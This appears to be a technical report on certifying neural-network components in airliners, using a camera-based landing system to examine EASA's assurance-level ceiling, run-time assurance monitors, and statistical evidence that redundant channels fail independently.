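EASA also classifies systems by AI level, a separate scale of how much authority the system has. At Level 2A, the system decides and acts, but a person can override everything it does. In one of EASA's examples, a pilot breaks off an automatic landing that the system has decided to continue, so the landing camera seems to belong at Level 2A. However, an authority might ask how well pilots can oversee a landing in fog when they cannot see the runway. EASA tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher level. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3, where human oversight is limited or absent.

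### Rules in force and drafts

Neither limit is law. The airworthiness rules in force, including the single-failure rule, apply to a learned component as they do to any other part. The documents specifically about learned components all have a weaker status than those rules.

| Document | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published guidance, not binding |
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed on 10 March 2026 |
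| EASA's second proposal, for individual aviation domains | Still to come in September 2026 |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

Issue 02 can still affect a particular aircraft, because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, the document in which the agency and an applicant settle an unusual point. EASA can also write special conditions, extra requirements for features the existing rules do not cover. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's AI certification projects included updates to special conditions for large aeroplanes.

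#### EASA's proposals

In response to the European Union's AI Act, EASA's NPA 2025-07 proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The regulatory team at CAE, a training company, describes them in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* as high-level requirements that do not depend on a particular technology or amend the rules for individual sectors.

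EASA plans to adapt the specifications to each aviation domain in a second proposal, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported was planned for 2026. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published this proposal or responded to the comments on the first. The makers of a landing camera therefore do not know how the specifications will connect to CS 25.1309. Level C is a sensible planning assumption because EASA's terms of reference base the rulemaking on Issue 02, but the final text could set a different limit.

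EASA (2026) announced in June that proposed Issue 03 extends the concept paper to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The proposal may also include a way to relax the level requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, describes a credit for "net safety benefit", under which EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably made operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The credit would have a floor and would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would not help the landing camera. Because the essay is for non-experts, it is weak evidence for the exact terms, and EASA may change them after the consultation.

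#### The industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is behind schedule. In August 2025, the committee hoped to publish it in June 2026, although SAE's first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of 2026 as the target for the standard and June 2027 for a companion report on use cases. Early users may therefore have to apply the standard for six months without its worked examples.

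#### The FAA

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and planned work but no limits on assurance levels. The FAA distinguishes models that are frozen before use from those that continue to learn, and it wants to introduce AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. It also intends to rely on industry standards where it can, which makes ED-324/ARP6983 more important in the United States. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, July 2026) described both the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance.

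#### A possible first approval

Soudain also said that EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026 and continue to assess its safety in service. A certified system would show applicants what evidence EASA accepts in practice. But the list of recent AI work that EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September did not include this approval. The project may still have been completed, but applicants cannot treat the system as a precedent.

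### The landing network with a conventional partner

Suppose the network replaces the radio beam as the source of the aircraft's sideways position, while the satellite and inertial cross-check stays in place. An undetected wrong position near the ground is still catastrophic. The failure set has two members: the network giving a wrong position and the cross-check missing the error.

The general table requires one member at level A or two at level B. The network cannot be assigned either level, so a single cross-check has to be at level A, the strictest, with the network at C. This rules out both allocations that were open for the beam. The only other arrangement that fits the table has two independent conventional checks at level B and the network as a third member at C.

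A level A cross-check may not be enough, because the network must also meet the assurance level required for the worst effect it can cause. If the network gives a wrong position at 20 feet in fog, the cross-check disconnects the automatic landing, and the hazard assessment may class that loss of guidance as hazardous. A mistake in the network could then cause a hazardous condition by itself, so the network would need level B, which EASA does not accept for a learned item.

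The designers would need another source of guidance that can finish the landing. A radio beam receiver at level B would be enough, and the network could then stay at level C. But this works only at airports that have a beam, and a landing camera is most useful at those that don't.

Unlike ordinary software, the network at level C also needs failure probabilities. EASA asks applicants to identify the learned item's failure modes and to choose performance measures that give an empirical probability for each failure mode that matters to the safety assessment. Applicants must also analyse what happens when the input falls outside the operational design domain. The overall risk must be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system.

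In its presentation, the SAE International and EUROCAE standards committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. These two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A landing network will be wrong on some images, so "correct" can only mean that its errors stay within the accepted amount. EASA's request for probabilities fits this meaning better than a verdict of correct or incorrect.

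### Two networks and the ban on reduction

Now suppose the manufacturer offers the camera only for landings in clear weather. The pilots would usually notice a wrong position and correct it, so the hazard assessment classes the failure condition as hazardous instead of catastrophic. The designers install two networks and a conventional comparator. For a hazardous condition, the general table allows two independent members at level C, and EASA accepts learned items at level C. Whether the design is acceptable depends on how one reads the ban on reduction.

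On a narrow reading, the ban applies only inside a constituent. Engineers give the constituent a level based on its role in the system, and every item inside has to meet that level. Two networks in separate constituents could then each be at level C. On a broad reading, no item may have a lower level because of an independent partner, even one in another constituent. Both networks would then have to be at level B, which EASA excludes.

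| Design | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: conventional part at A, network at C | Acceptable | Not acceptable, since the network would need A |
| Hazardous: two networks at C in separate constituents | Acceptable | Not acceptable, since both would need B |
| Hazardous: two networks at C in one constituent | Not acceptable | Not acceptable |
| Major: two networks at D in separate constituents | Acceptable | Acceptable only if both are raised to C |
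| Major: one network at C | Acceptable | Acceptable |

EASA's statement that different constituents may have different levels seems to support the narrow reading but doesn't prove it, since the levels might differ only because the constituents contribute to different failure conditions. For example, a network that reads runway signs could be level C and another that suggests radio frequencies level D, without anyone claiming that the two are independent.

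More seriously, the broad reading would exclude learned components from every failure set for a hazardous or catastrophic condition, however strong the conventional protection. It would forbid even a network at level C beside a level A cross-check, because the network would have to be at level A without that independent check. If EASA had meant to exclude learned components this way, it could have said so directly. Instead, it limited the level of the items and told applicants to use standards that give credit for independence.

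The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, but a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on it for two networks. EASA's reasons for the ban are limited experience and missing means of compliance, and these apply equally to a claim that two networks err independently. The narrow reading would also let the manufacturer make the design acceptable by drawing two boundaries on a diagram instead of one, without changing either network. An authority could reasonably accept the network beside a conventional level A part but refuse the pair of networks, because the evidence for independence is much stronger with the conventional part.

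The committee's presentation is similarly ambiguous. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, nobody may use the standard if the outcome of the hazard assessment is above IDAL C. But the hazard assessment sets only the starting level, and a claim of independence may later lower the item's level. The standard covers the network beside the level A cross-check if this limit applies to the item's final level, but not if it applies to the starting level.

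The choice of reading matters less for a major failure condition. The runway sign study by Dmitriev and colleagues, which predates Issue 02, put two networks at level D in a level C system. This is still possible under the narrow reading if each network is its own constituent. The broad reading requires both networks to be at level C, which EASA accepts, so the design would remain possible but take more work. The developers could no longer use the architecture to justify five of the level C software objectives, and would have to meet them for each network or agree on substitutes with the authority.

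### Is level C the right place to stop?

The argument for the ceiling is strongest for a network that processes images, because nobody can trace its detailed design directly to requirements. A developer could follow every other level A procedure and still lack that traceability evidence. SAE International and EUROCAE present both the ceiling and the exclusion of models that learn in use as guards against the uncertainties of a new technology.

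The ceiling also limits the damage from a mistaken claim of independence. For a catastrophic condition, it requires the manufacturer to include conventional parts developed at level A or B. If the network makes more errors than expected from its tests, those parts can still catch them.

The ceiling may keep useful equipment out of aircraft, which is one argument for relaxing it. EASA accepts that some AI applications bring safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If pilots would otherwise land by eye at an airport without a beam, a learned landing system should be compared with the pilots' errors, not with a level A system that the airport cannot support. This is a good reason to consider a credit for net safety benefit, but a weaker reason to apply the credit to catastrophic conditions, because a network that prevents many small accidents can also introduce a new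 cause of a large one. The limits reported for Proposed Issue 03 would therefore be sensible.

A uniform ceiling also applies regardless of how simple a network is. Suppose a small network replaces a stored table with three inputs, each of which can take 200 values. A computer can compare the network with the table on all eight million combinations of inputs. It seems that the existing exception for simple, completely testable parts should cover this network. The exception would not cover the landing network, which has far too many possible input images to test.

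Manufacturers can also object that the ceiling makes it hard to gain the experience EASA wants before it relaxes the ceiling. One way around this is to run a system in service to collect data, which the essay on Proposed Issue 03 calls "shadow operations". The landing network could estimate the aircraft's position on every approach without steering, while engineers compare its estimates with accurate satellite positions.

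The amount of service data needed depends on the failure rate to be shown. If a network makes no dangerous error in n representative landings, engineers can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n. A fleet of 500 aircraft that each land four times a day makes 2,000 landings a day. It would need five months to make the 300,000 error-free landings that support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per landing, the limit for a major failure condition, and about 41 years to make the 30 million that support 10⁻⁷, the limit for a hazardous one. Assurance levels do not convert into failure rates, but this difference means that service data could support a network in a level C role much sooner than in a level B role.

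Even the five-month estimate is optimistic, because most landings take place in clear weather and the fleet would take much longer to collect enough approaches in fog, snow or low sun. If the developers retrained the network to correct an error, they also could not simply carry over the count from the old version.

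## Pairing a learned component with a conventional monitor

Because EASA accepts learned components only up to level C, a landing network whose errors could be catastrophic must be paired with a conventional component at level A. In the usual arrangement, called run-time assurance, the network estimates a position and a run-time monitor checks it in flight. A switch passes the position on if the check succeeds, and a simple fallback takes over if it fails. A run-time monitor can be much simpler than the monitor channel in an Airbus flight control computer, because it checks only whether the result is safe to use and does not repeat the main calculation.

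*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the supervised component was a person. A student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

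That system had to detect an approaching collision, but it did not have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying. Run-time assurance is attractive for neural networks for the same reason. Engineers can verify the monitor and fallback without a list of the network's failure modes, and they do not have to repeat that work whenever developers change the network.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

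In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha used in an aerospace context in 2001. In this architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, more trustworthy one protects it. Sha described this as using "simplicity to control complexity".

ASTM, a US standards body, included the idea in its standard F3269, first published as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) and then in a second edition as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it with unmanned aircraft in mind and says only that it may apply to some aspects of crewed aircraft. The maker of an airliner's landing camera would therefore need the authority's agreement to use the standard.

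The standard's term for the untrusted part is the "complex function", which Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies to learned components. Four trusted parts surround it:

- The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what the other trusted parts can safely use.
- The safety monitor compares the complex function's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a trigger threshold.
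- The switch connects exactly one source to the rest of the aircraft at any time.
- One or more recovery functions provide an alternative output that keeps the aircraft safe.

The designer sets two limits. The outer limit marks where the aircraft stops being safe, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The trigger threshold lies inside that limit so that the fallback can act before the aircraft crosses it.

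The designer also has to calculate coverage, the set of conditions in which the arrangement gives protection:

coverage = (conditions where a monitor works) ∩ (conditions where a fallback works).

ASTM requires the aircraft to use the system only within this overlap. If the landing monitor relies on satellite signals, for example, coverage ends when those signals fail, even if the network and the fallback are both working.

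Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the safety assessment requires for the task the complex function performs. For automatic landing, that is level A. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

### Eight patterns and their weaknesses

The 2023 study by Fenn and colleagues assesses eight ways to build a learned component into an aircraft system.

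| Pattern | How it works | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | The learned component works alone | Perhaps acceptable where safety requirements are minimal, unlikely to be where they are moderate or higher |
| Active component with monitor | A monitor disconnects the output or marks it invalid | Suits functions whose loss matters less than wrong output; simple range checks may not be enough |
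| Active component with backup | The component detects its own failure and hands over | Little evidence that learned components can diagnose their own errors |
| Monitor and backup combined | A monitor switches to the backup | Covers the gaps in the two previous patterns, but the monitor may be costly to develop |
| Run-time assurance | Trusted monitors, a switch and alternative functions surround the component | Works well in aviation, but may not catch every failure of a learned component |
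| Value overriding | A safe value replaces any output that is too uncertain | Unlikely to be acceptable as proposed, especially at high assurance levels |
| Function modification | Ordinary code corrects the output, for example by enlarging the box around a detected object | Cannot correct for an object that the network missed, so it needs other protection |
| Input partitioning and selection | Different channels handle different parts of the input range | The learned channel keeps the full assurance level |

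Value overriding comes from work on cars. It depends on the network's uncertainty estimate being high when its output is wrong, but the estimate can be low even when the network is wrong about unfamiliar images. Some versions also accept more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues object that this reduces the safety margins that aviation rules reserve for unforeseen conditions.

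The study's example of input partitioning is a collision avoidance system for drones. Neural networks replace most of a large lookup table, and the table takes over where the networks perform poorly. A conventional channel that was correct everywhere could do the whole job, but in this case adding the networks saves memory and power.

Fenn and colleagues give three conditions for run-time assurance with a level A monitor and a level C network. First, the network must be at level C or above, and the designer may claim credit for the architecture only once. Second, the monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the network in all operating conditions. Third, no failure of the network may cause the monitor to fail. Partitioning or separate hardware can meet the third condition, but Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether a learned component can meet the first two.

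### A monitor that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that if a monitor is so simple that it may contain no dangerous fault at all, an assessor can make a stronger reliability argument than for two ordinary programs. The work grew out of assessing the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which had two channels that could each shut down the reactor. One had about 100,000 lines of code, and the other was hard-wired and much simpler.

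Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

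P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB.

If both probabilities are 10⁻³, the system fails on at most one demand in a million.

Multiplying is valid here because whether B contains a fault does not vary from one demand to the next. With two ordinary programs, a difficult landing can make them more likely to fail together, so their joint failure probability includes a covariance.

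The argument requires B to be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, with support such as a formal proof and failure-free tests. A single failure in those tests disproves the claim, and the developers have to replace the channel. The two channels must also share very little. A learned monitor is a poor candidate for B because nobody can examine its behaviour completely enough to claim it is perfect.

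#### What remains dependent

The formula treats pA and pB as known numbers, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. If A fails in testing, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and therefore trust B less.

Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels, and suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for it. The bound becomes approximately C + PA × PB, where PA is the assessor's estimate of the probability that A fails and PB is the assessor's estimate of the probability that B is imperfect. If PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of it comes from C. If both are 10⁻³, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and C contributes ten times as much as the product.

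They also describe a method by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't assume independent beliefs. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, because the two doubts, 5% and 10%, add up to 15%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) later returned to the problem of linked beliefs.

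#### The figures for a landing

For a component under continuous monitoring, Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound:

rate of undetected failure ≤ M + FA × PB.

M is the rate of failures caused by anything the component and monitor share, FA is the component's own failure rate, and PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Good design is expected to make M very small.

If a network is dangerously wrong on one landing in a thousand and its monitor has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect, the calculated risk is 10⁻⁶ per landing even with M at zero, a thousand times the catastrophic limit. To reach 10⁻⁹ with the same monitor, the network would have to be dangerously wrong on fewer than one landing in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million error-free landings, or four years for the fleet of 500 aircraft considered earlier.

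#### The right code for the wrong property

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had caused this by resetting a data bus. It treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

Littlewood and Rushby point out that this monitor did what its designers had specified. A monitor is perfect if it implements its check correctly, even if the check is a poor indicator of danger. The check may indicate danger correctly on some occasions and not on others, so engineers have to estimate its reliability. In the landing example, the code that compares the network's position with a satellite position may be perfect, but the satellite position will sometimes be wrong. The formula does not cover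 that error, so the safety assessment needs a separate estimate for it.

### Control and perception

Run-time assurance works best when engineers can write down what is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, which is a short formula that uses only their positions.

Even here, the monitor must do more than check the constraint at each moment. It has to act while the fallback can still keep the machine within the constraint. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the constraint because it has not hit the wall, but it can't stop in time. For a controller, engineers can often use the laws of motion to calculate when the monitor must act.

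This method does not carry over directly to the landing network, because the network outputs an estimate of the aircraft's position. A reported offset of 30 metres is dangerous only if it is wrong, and the monitor, like the range check at a partition's port, cannot detect that from the value alone. It therefore needs its own information about the aircraft's position.

#### Checks that use the network's own output

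One approach is to look for inconsistencies within a single image. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway, estimates its uncertainty about each and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The system checks for inconsistencies with a method adapted from one that satellite receivers use to find a faulty signal.

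If the network marks the four corners of the runway, it gives eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two spare measurements can reveal that one corner doesn't fit with the rest. But if a snowplough has cleared a strip to one side of the runway and the network marks that strip's corners instead, all four may fit together well, and the system would then accept a wrong position.

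The uncertainty estimates have a similar limit. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) reports well-calibrated estimates on landing images, meaning that the predicted uncertainty matches the observed errors across a set of images. The network may still output low uncertainty for an individual image on which its prediction is wrong.

#### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector warns when an image is unlike those used in training, but it does not check whether the network's answer is wrong. It could help with a snowy runway if the training data contained no snow. If the data contained many snowy runways with wrong labels, it would not help, because it would not flag snow as unusual.

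Fenn and colleagues note that many of these detectors are learned. A learned detector could not serve as the level A monitor that the landing network needs. A conventional monitor would instead check whether conditions are inside the operational design domain, but that requires a complete definition of the domain, which is hard to write for images. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), studies of vision-only landing rarely define their domain in detail. The network also fails on some images that look ordinary, and nobody can specify a monitor for failures they have not anticipated.

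These objections hold whatever the detection rate, and a measured rate would apply only to the kinds of unusual image the testers chose. Even a detector that caught 95% of the network's dangerous errors would cut an error rate of 10⁻³ per landing only to 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 50,000 times the catastrophic limit. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images from a camera taking 20 images per second, it would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Combining several images would help less than it might seem, because successive images are very similar.

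An out-of-distribution detector is useful as an additional warning, for example to prompt the crew to abandon an approach early, but it cannot replace a separate source of position data.

### Where the pair can fail together

A separate monitor may still depend on the same things as the network, such as a sensor. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens can cause errors in both. Fenn and colleagues discuss a proposal by Jha, Rushby and Shankar that monitors should still use the main system's sensors, on the grounds that a monitor's own sensing will be less capable. This is a trade-off, but for the landing system a coarse position from another source is more useful than a precise one from the same images.

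The monitor and the network can also share data further along the chain. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* describes landing systems that use a filter to combine the camera's estimate with data from other sensors. If the monitor took its reference position from the filter's output, it would partly be comparing the network's estimate with itself. The monitor needs the satellite and inertial data from before the filter.

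Developers may also create a shared error when they label the training images. Suppose they calculate the true position for each image with the same software that the monitor uses in flight. In the earlier crosswind example, the antenna is 3.5 metres to one side of the wheels. If the software corrects for this offset in the wrong direction, its positions are 7 metres out. The network learns the error from its labels, so its output matches the monitor's even though both are wrong.

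Designers can introduce dependence when they try to avoid false alarms. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a faulty fuel computer's commands were no longer reaching the pumps. A separate unit detected the low fuel and generated a warning, but the warning system was designed to ignore such warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, and it still treated one of them as healthy. The designers probably added this rule because the fuel computers had better data and the separate unit might raise false alarms.

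The fallback can also share a source of failure with the monitor. Suppose the monitor compares the network's output with the satellite position, and the autopilot switches to satellite guidance if they disagree. If the satellite position suddenly becomes wrong, the monitor rejects the network's correct output and the autopilot steers by the bad position. One failure causes both the switch and the wrong guidance, so this design breaks the single-failure rule.

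### Time to recover and false alarms

ASTM requires the designer to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. For the landing system, suppose the following:

- The aircraft becomes unsafe if it is more than 10 metres from its intended path.
- The satellite position may itself be wrong by 2 metres.
- After a network error, the aircraft drifts sideways at 2 metres per second.
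- Data delays, the comparison, the switch and the aircraft's response take 2 seconds in total.

The aircraft drifts another 4 metres during those 2 seconds, so the highest safe trigger threshold is 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 metres.

On a normal approach at 70 metres per second, the last 300 feet of descent take about 25 seconds, or 500 comparisons at 20 per second. If the difference between two healthy positions has a standard deviation of 1 metre, it exceeds 4 metres by chance on about one landing in 32. Reducing the total delay by half a second would allow a threshold of 5 metres, which would reduce false alarms to about one in 3,500 landings.

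The earlier remedy of requiring three excesses in a row does little against slowly changing satellite errors, because these errors persist from one comparison to the next.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. Littlewood and Rushby argue that when a false alarm would have serious consequences, there must be very strong evidence that the monitor will not raise one. For the landing camera, a false alarm would be serious close to the ground in fog, where the system needs a fallback that can finish the landing.

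Switching between the network and the fallback can also cause problems. If the difference stays near the threshold, the system may switch back and forth repeatedly, which engineers call chattering. The designer can prevent this by keeping the fallback in control for the rest of the approach once it takes over. The first switch can still cause a sudden manoeuvre. If the fallback places the aircraft 5 metres to the left of the network's estimate, the autopilot may bank sharply close to the ground. ASTM requires the designer to prevent harmful jumps of this kind.

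A fault in the switch or fallback can remain hidden because they rarely operate. ASTM requires the fallback's output to be available when the monitor selects it. To test this, the system could briefly hand control to the fallback at 1,000 feet on every approach. That would find a broken switch, but not a problem that appears only at 20 feet in a crosswind. Engineers would have to test such cases in simulators and flight trials, starting with the aircraft in many wrong positions.

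### A monitor for the landing camera

The landing monitor could make three comparisons, each with a source that doesn't use the camera.

| Network output | Compared with | What the check catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | Satellite and inertial position, with the stored runway location | Offsets above 4 metres | Smaller offsets, and errors that both positions share |
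| Height | Radio altimeter | A wrong height over the runway | Errors before the runway, where the ground may be higher or lower |
| Change in position between images | Motion measured by the inertial unit | Sudden jumps | A wrong position that moves smoothly with the aircraft |

The sideways check is the most important because a network that mistakes a snowbank for the runway edge may be off by a constant 30 metres, an error the other two checks don't detect.

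The inertial unit also helps check the satellite data. If the satellite position moves 8 metres sideways in a second while the inertial unit measures almost no sideways motion, the satellite position is probably wrong. ASTM calls this kind of test dynamic consistency and requires the input manager to perform it. Once the satellite position fails the test, the monitor has no reliable reference and coverage ends, so the crew should abandon the landing if the aircraft is still high enough.

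The fallback depends on height. Higher up, the autopilot can climb away using the inertial unit's measurements of attitude, without knowing where the runway is. Close to the ground, it can follow the radio beam if the airport has one. At other airports, the inertial unit might estimate the aircraft's current position from the satellite position a few seconds before the alarm. An error of half a metre per second in its measured sideways speed would add 2.5 metres of position error in five seconds. That may be tolerable, but the starting position could already be wrong if the satellite data had been drifting slowly.

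If satellite and inertial data are good enough to check the network, the aircraft could perhaps land using them alone, so a designer has to justify adding a camera. The best justification is that the network's errors have different causes from errors in the satellite and inertial data, so comparing the two catches errors that either would pass on alone. The network may also be more precise than the satellite position. But if the aircraft needs that precision to land safely, the monitor cannot protect it, because the monitor does not detect errors smaller than its threshold.

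The monitor would also miss a network error if the satellite position happened to be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Engineers can argue that this is rare because snow does not affect satellite signals, but they still need an estimate of how often large satellite errors occur. The monitor checks only position and motion, so it would not react to a vehicle standing on the runway.

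## Building and judging the evidence of independence

A manufacturer that pairs the landing network with a satellite cross-check or a second network has to show how rarely both are wrong on the same landing. EASA gives little guidance on this in Issue 02 of its concept paper. It tells applicants who duplicate a function to take particular care that duplication brings the improvement they expect, for example by "checking that items required to be independent have uncorrelated errors". That sentence sets no limit on the correlation and no minimum number of tests.

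Engineers need more than a correlation before they can put a figure in a fault tree. They can work in this order:

1. State the claim as an upper limit on joint failure.
2. List the causes that the two channels might share.
3. Collect test landings that represent operation.
4. Count the landings on which both channels are wrong.
5. Divide the count by condition.
6. Bound the uncertainty.
7. Carry the bounded figure into the fault tree.

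Engineers take the list of causes from the common mode analysis, which they extend for neural networks to cover labels, missing scenes and pretrained weights. They need the list before testing so they know which conditions to include.

### What a low correlation can hide

Suppose engineers run two networks on 100,000 independent landings, and each network is wrong on 1,000 of them, or 1%. If the errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on about 10 landings. The engineers count 180. When both networks have the same error rate p, the correlation φ between their errors equals the error consistency κ introduced earlier:

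φ = (P(both wrong) − p²) / (p × (1 − p)) = (0.0018 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.17.

At a correlation of 0.17, which counts as weak in many fields, the pair here fails 18 times as often as predicted, and the second network is wrong on 18% of the landings that the first gets wrong.

The same correlation does more damage as the networks improve. Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures as 1 + φ(1 − p)/p, which grows as p shrinks:

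| Error rate of each network | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, at a correlation of 0.17 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 18 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 170 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1,700 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 17,000 |

A small test can miss the dependence. On 1,000 landings, each of these networks would be wrong about 10 times. The second network is also wrong on 18% of the landings where the first is wrong, but there is a 14% chance that the test shows no shared errors. In that case, the measured correlation would be slightly negative, and the applicant could truthfully report uncorrelated errors.

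Correlating position errors in metres is no safer, because ordinary scatter dominates the result. Suppose two networks have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, except that on one landing in 100,000 both place the aircraft 30 metres to the same side. The correlation is only about 0.009, but the shared error is 10,000 times more frequent than the catastrophic limit allows. A test of 10,000 landings would probably include no such case.

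### Stating the claim as a limit

A better claim names the event and gives it a limit. For the landing network and its satellite cross-check, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

- On landings inside the operational design domain, the network's sideways position is wrong by more than 10 metres below 300 feet, and the cross-check fails to disconnect the automatic landing within 2 seconds, on no more than one landing in 100,000, with 95% confidence.

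This wording is more specific than "uncorrelated errors". The unit is a landing rather than an image, an error counts only if it is large enough to be dangerous, and a cross-check that reacts too late counts as a failure. With two networks and a comparator, the engineers would also record whether the two wrong positions were close enough to each other to pass the comparison.

The limit has to come from the safety assessment. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works through a single-channel example, a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The fault tree allows the learned component to miss a sign on at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches the sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6.

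Pai treats the images as independent. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability m, the component fails when it misses at least 7 of the 12:

P(sign missed) = sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The result reaches the limit when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and leaves a margin. He then calculates that a test needs at least 26,393 independent samples to keep the difference between measured and true error rates below 0.012, except with a probability of one in a thousand.

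Pai acknowledges that successive images of one sign are not independent, and concludes that the model can be used to set requirements but not to verify them. Suppose glare hides the sign in all 12 images on one approach in ten, and the network is right on all the other approaches. It misses the sign in 10% of images, as the requirement permits, but the system fails on 10% of taxi operations, 500 times the limit. Pai keeps the limit per taxi operation as a separate requirement, and an assessor should want to see that requirement tested. Showing that the system meets it would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss.

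Pai's sample-size formula also suits common errors better than rare ones. The number of samples grows with the square of the precision, so measuring a joint failure rate to within 10⁻⁵ would take about 38 billion samples at the same confidence. Pai calls the formula a pessimistic worst case, and methods designed for rare events need far fewer samples.

### Landings that represent operation

In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) set out the evidence they consider necessary for a learned component, but they do not say how much would be sufficient. Test data should be independent of the training data and should match the operating environment, with each condition appearing as often as it does in operation.

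Developers often balance a dataset so that rare classes appear as often as common ones. This can help a network learn, but it makes the dataset a biased sample of operating conditions. If 25% of test landings are snowy but only 2.5% of real ones are, engineers have to reweight the results before they quote an overall rate.

Agogino and colleagues also ask for test data with the same distribution as the training data. Such data is sound for checking whether a network has learned its examples, but poor for finding errors that two networks share. If neither training set contains snow over the runway edge, test sets drawn from the same collections will not contain it either. The joint test needs landing data collected by working from the description of the operational design domain rather than from either team's images.

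Random sampling also becomes less useful as a component improves. According to the NASA report, random testing is insufficient for a well-trained component, and tests of extreme and unusual conditions are needed. The report warns that testers who are not independent of the developers may bias the selection of these conditions. One remedy it describes is adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program varies the simulated environment until the system fails. Engineers could use such a program to search for conditions that make both channels fail. The number of joint failures it found would not give a failure rate, because the program deliberately searches for conditions that cause failure.

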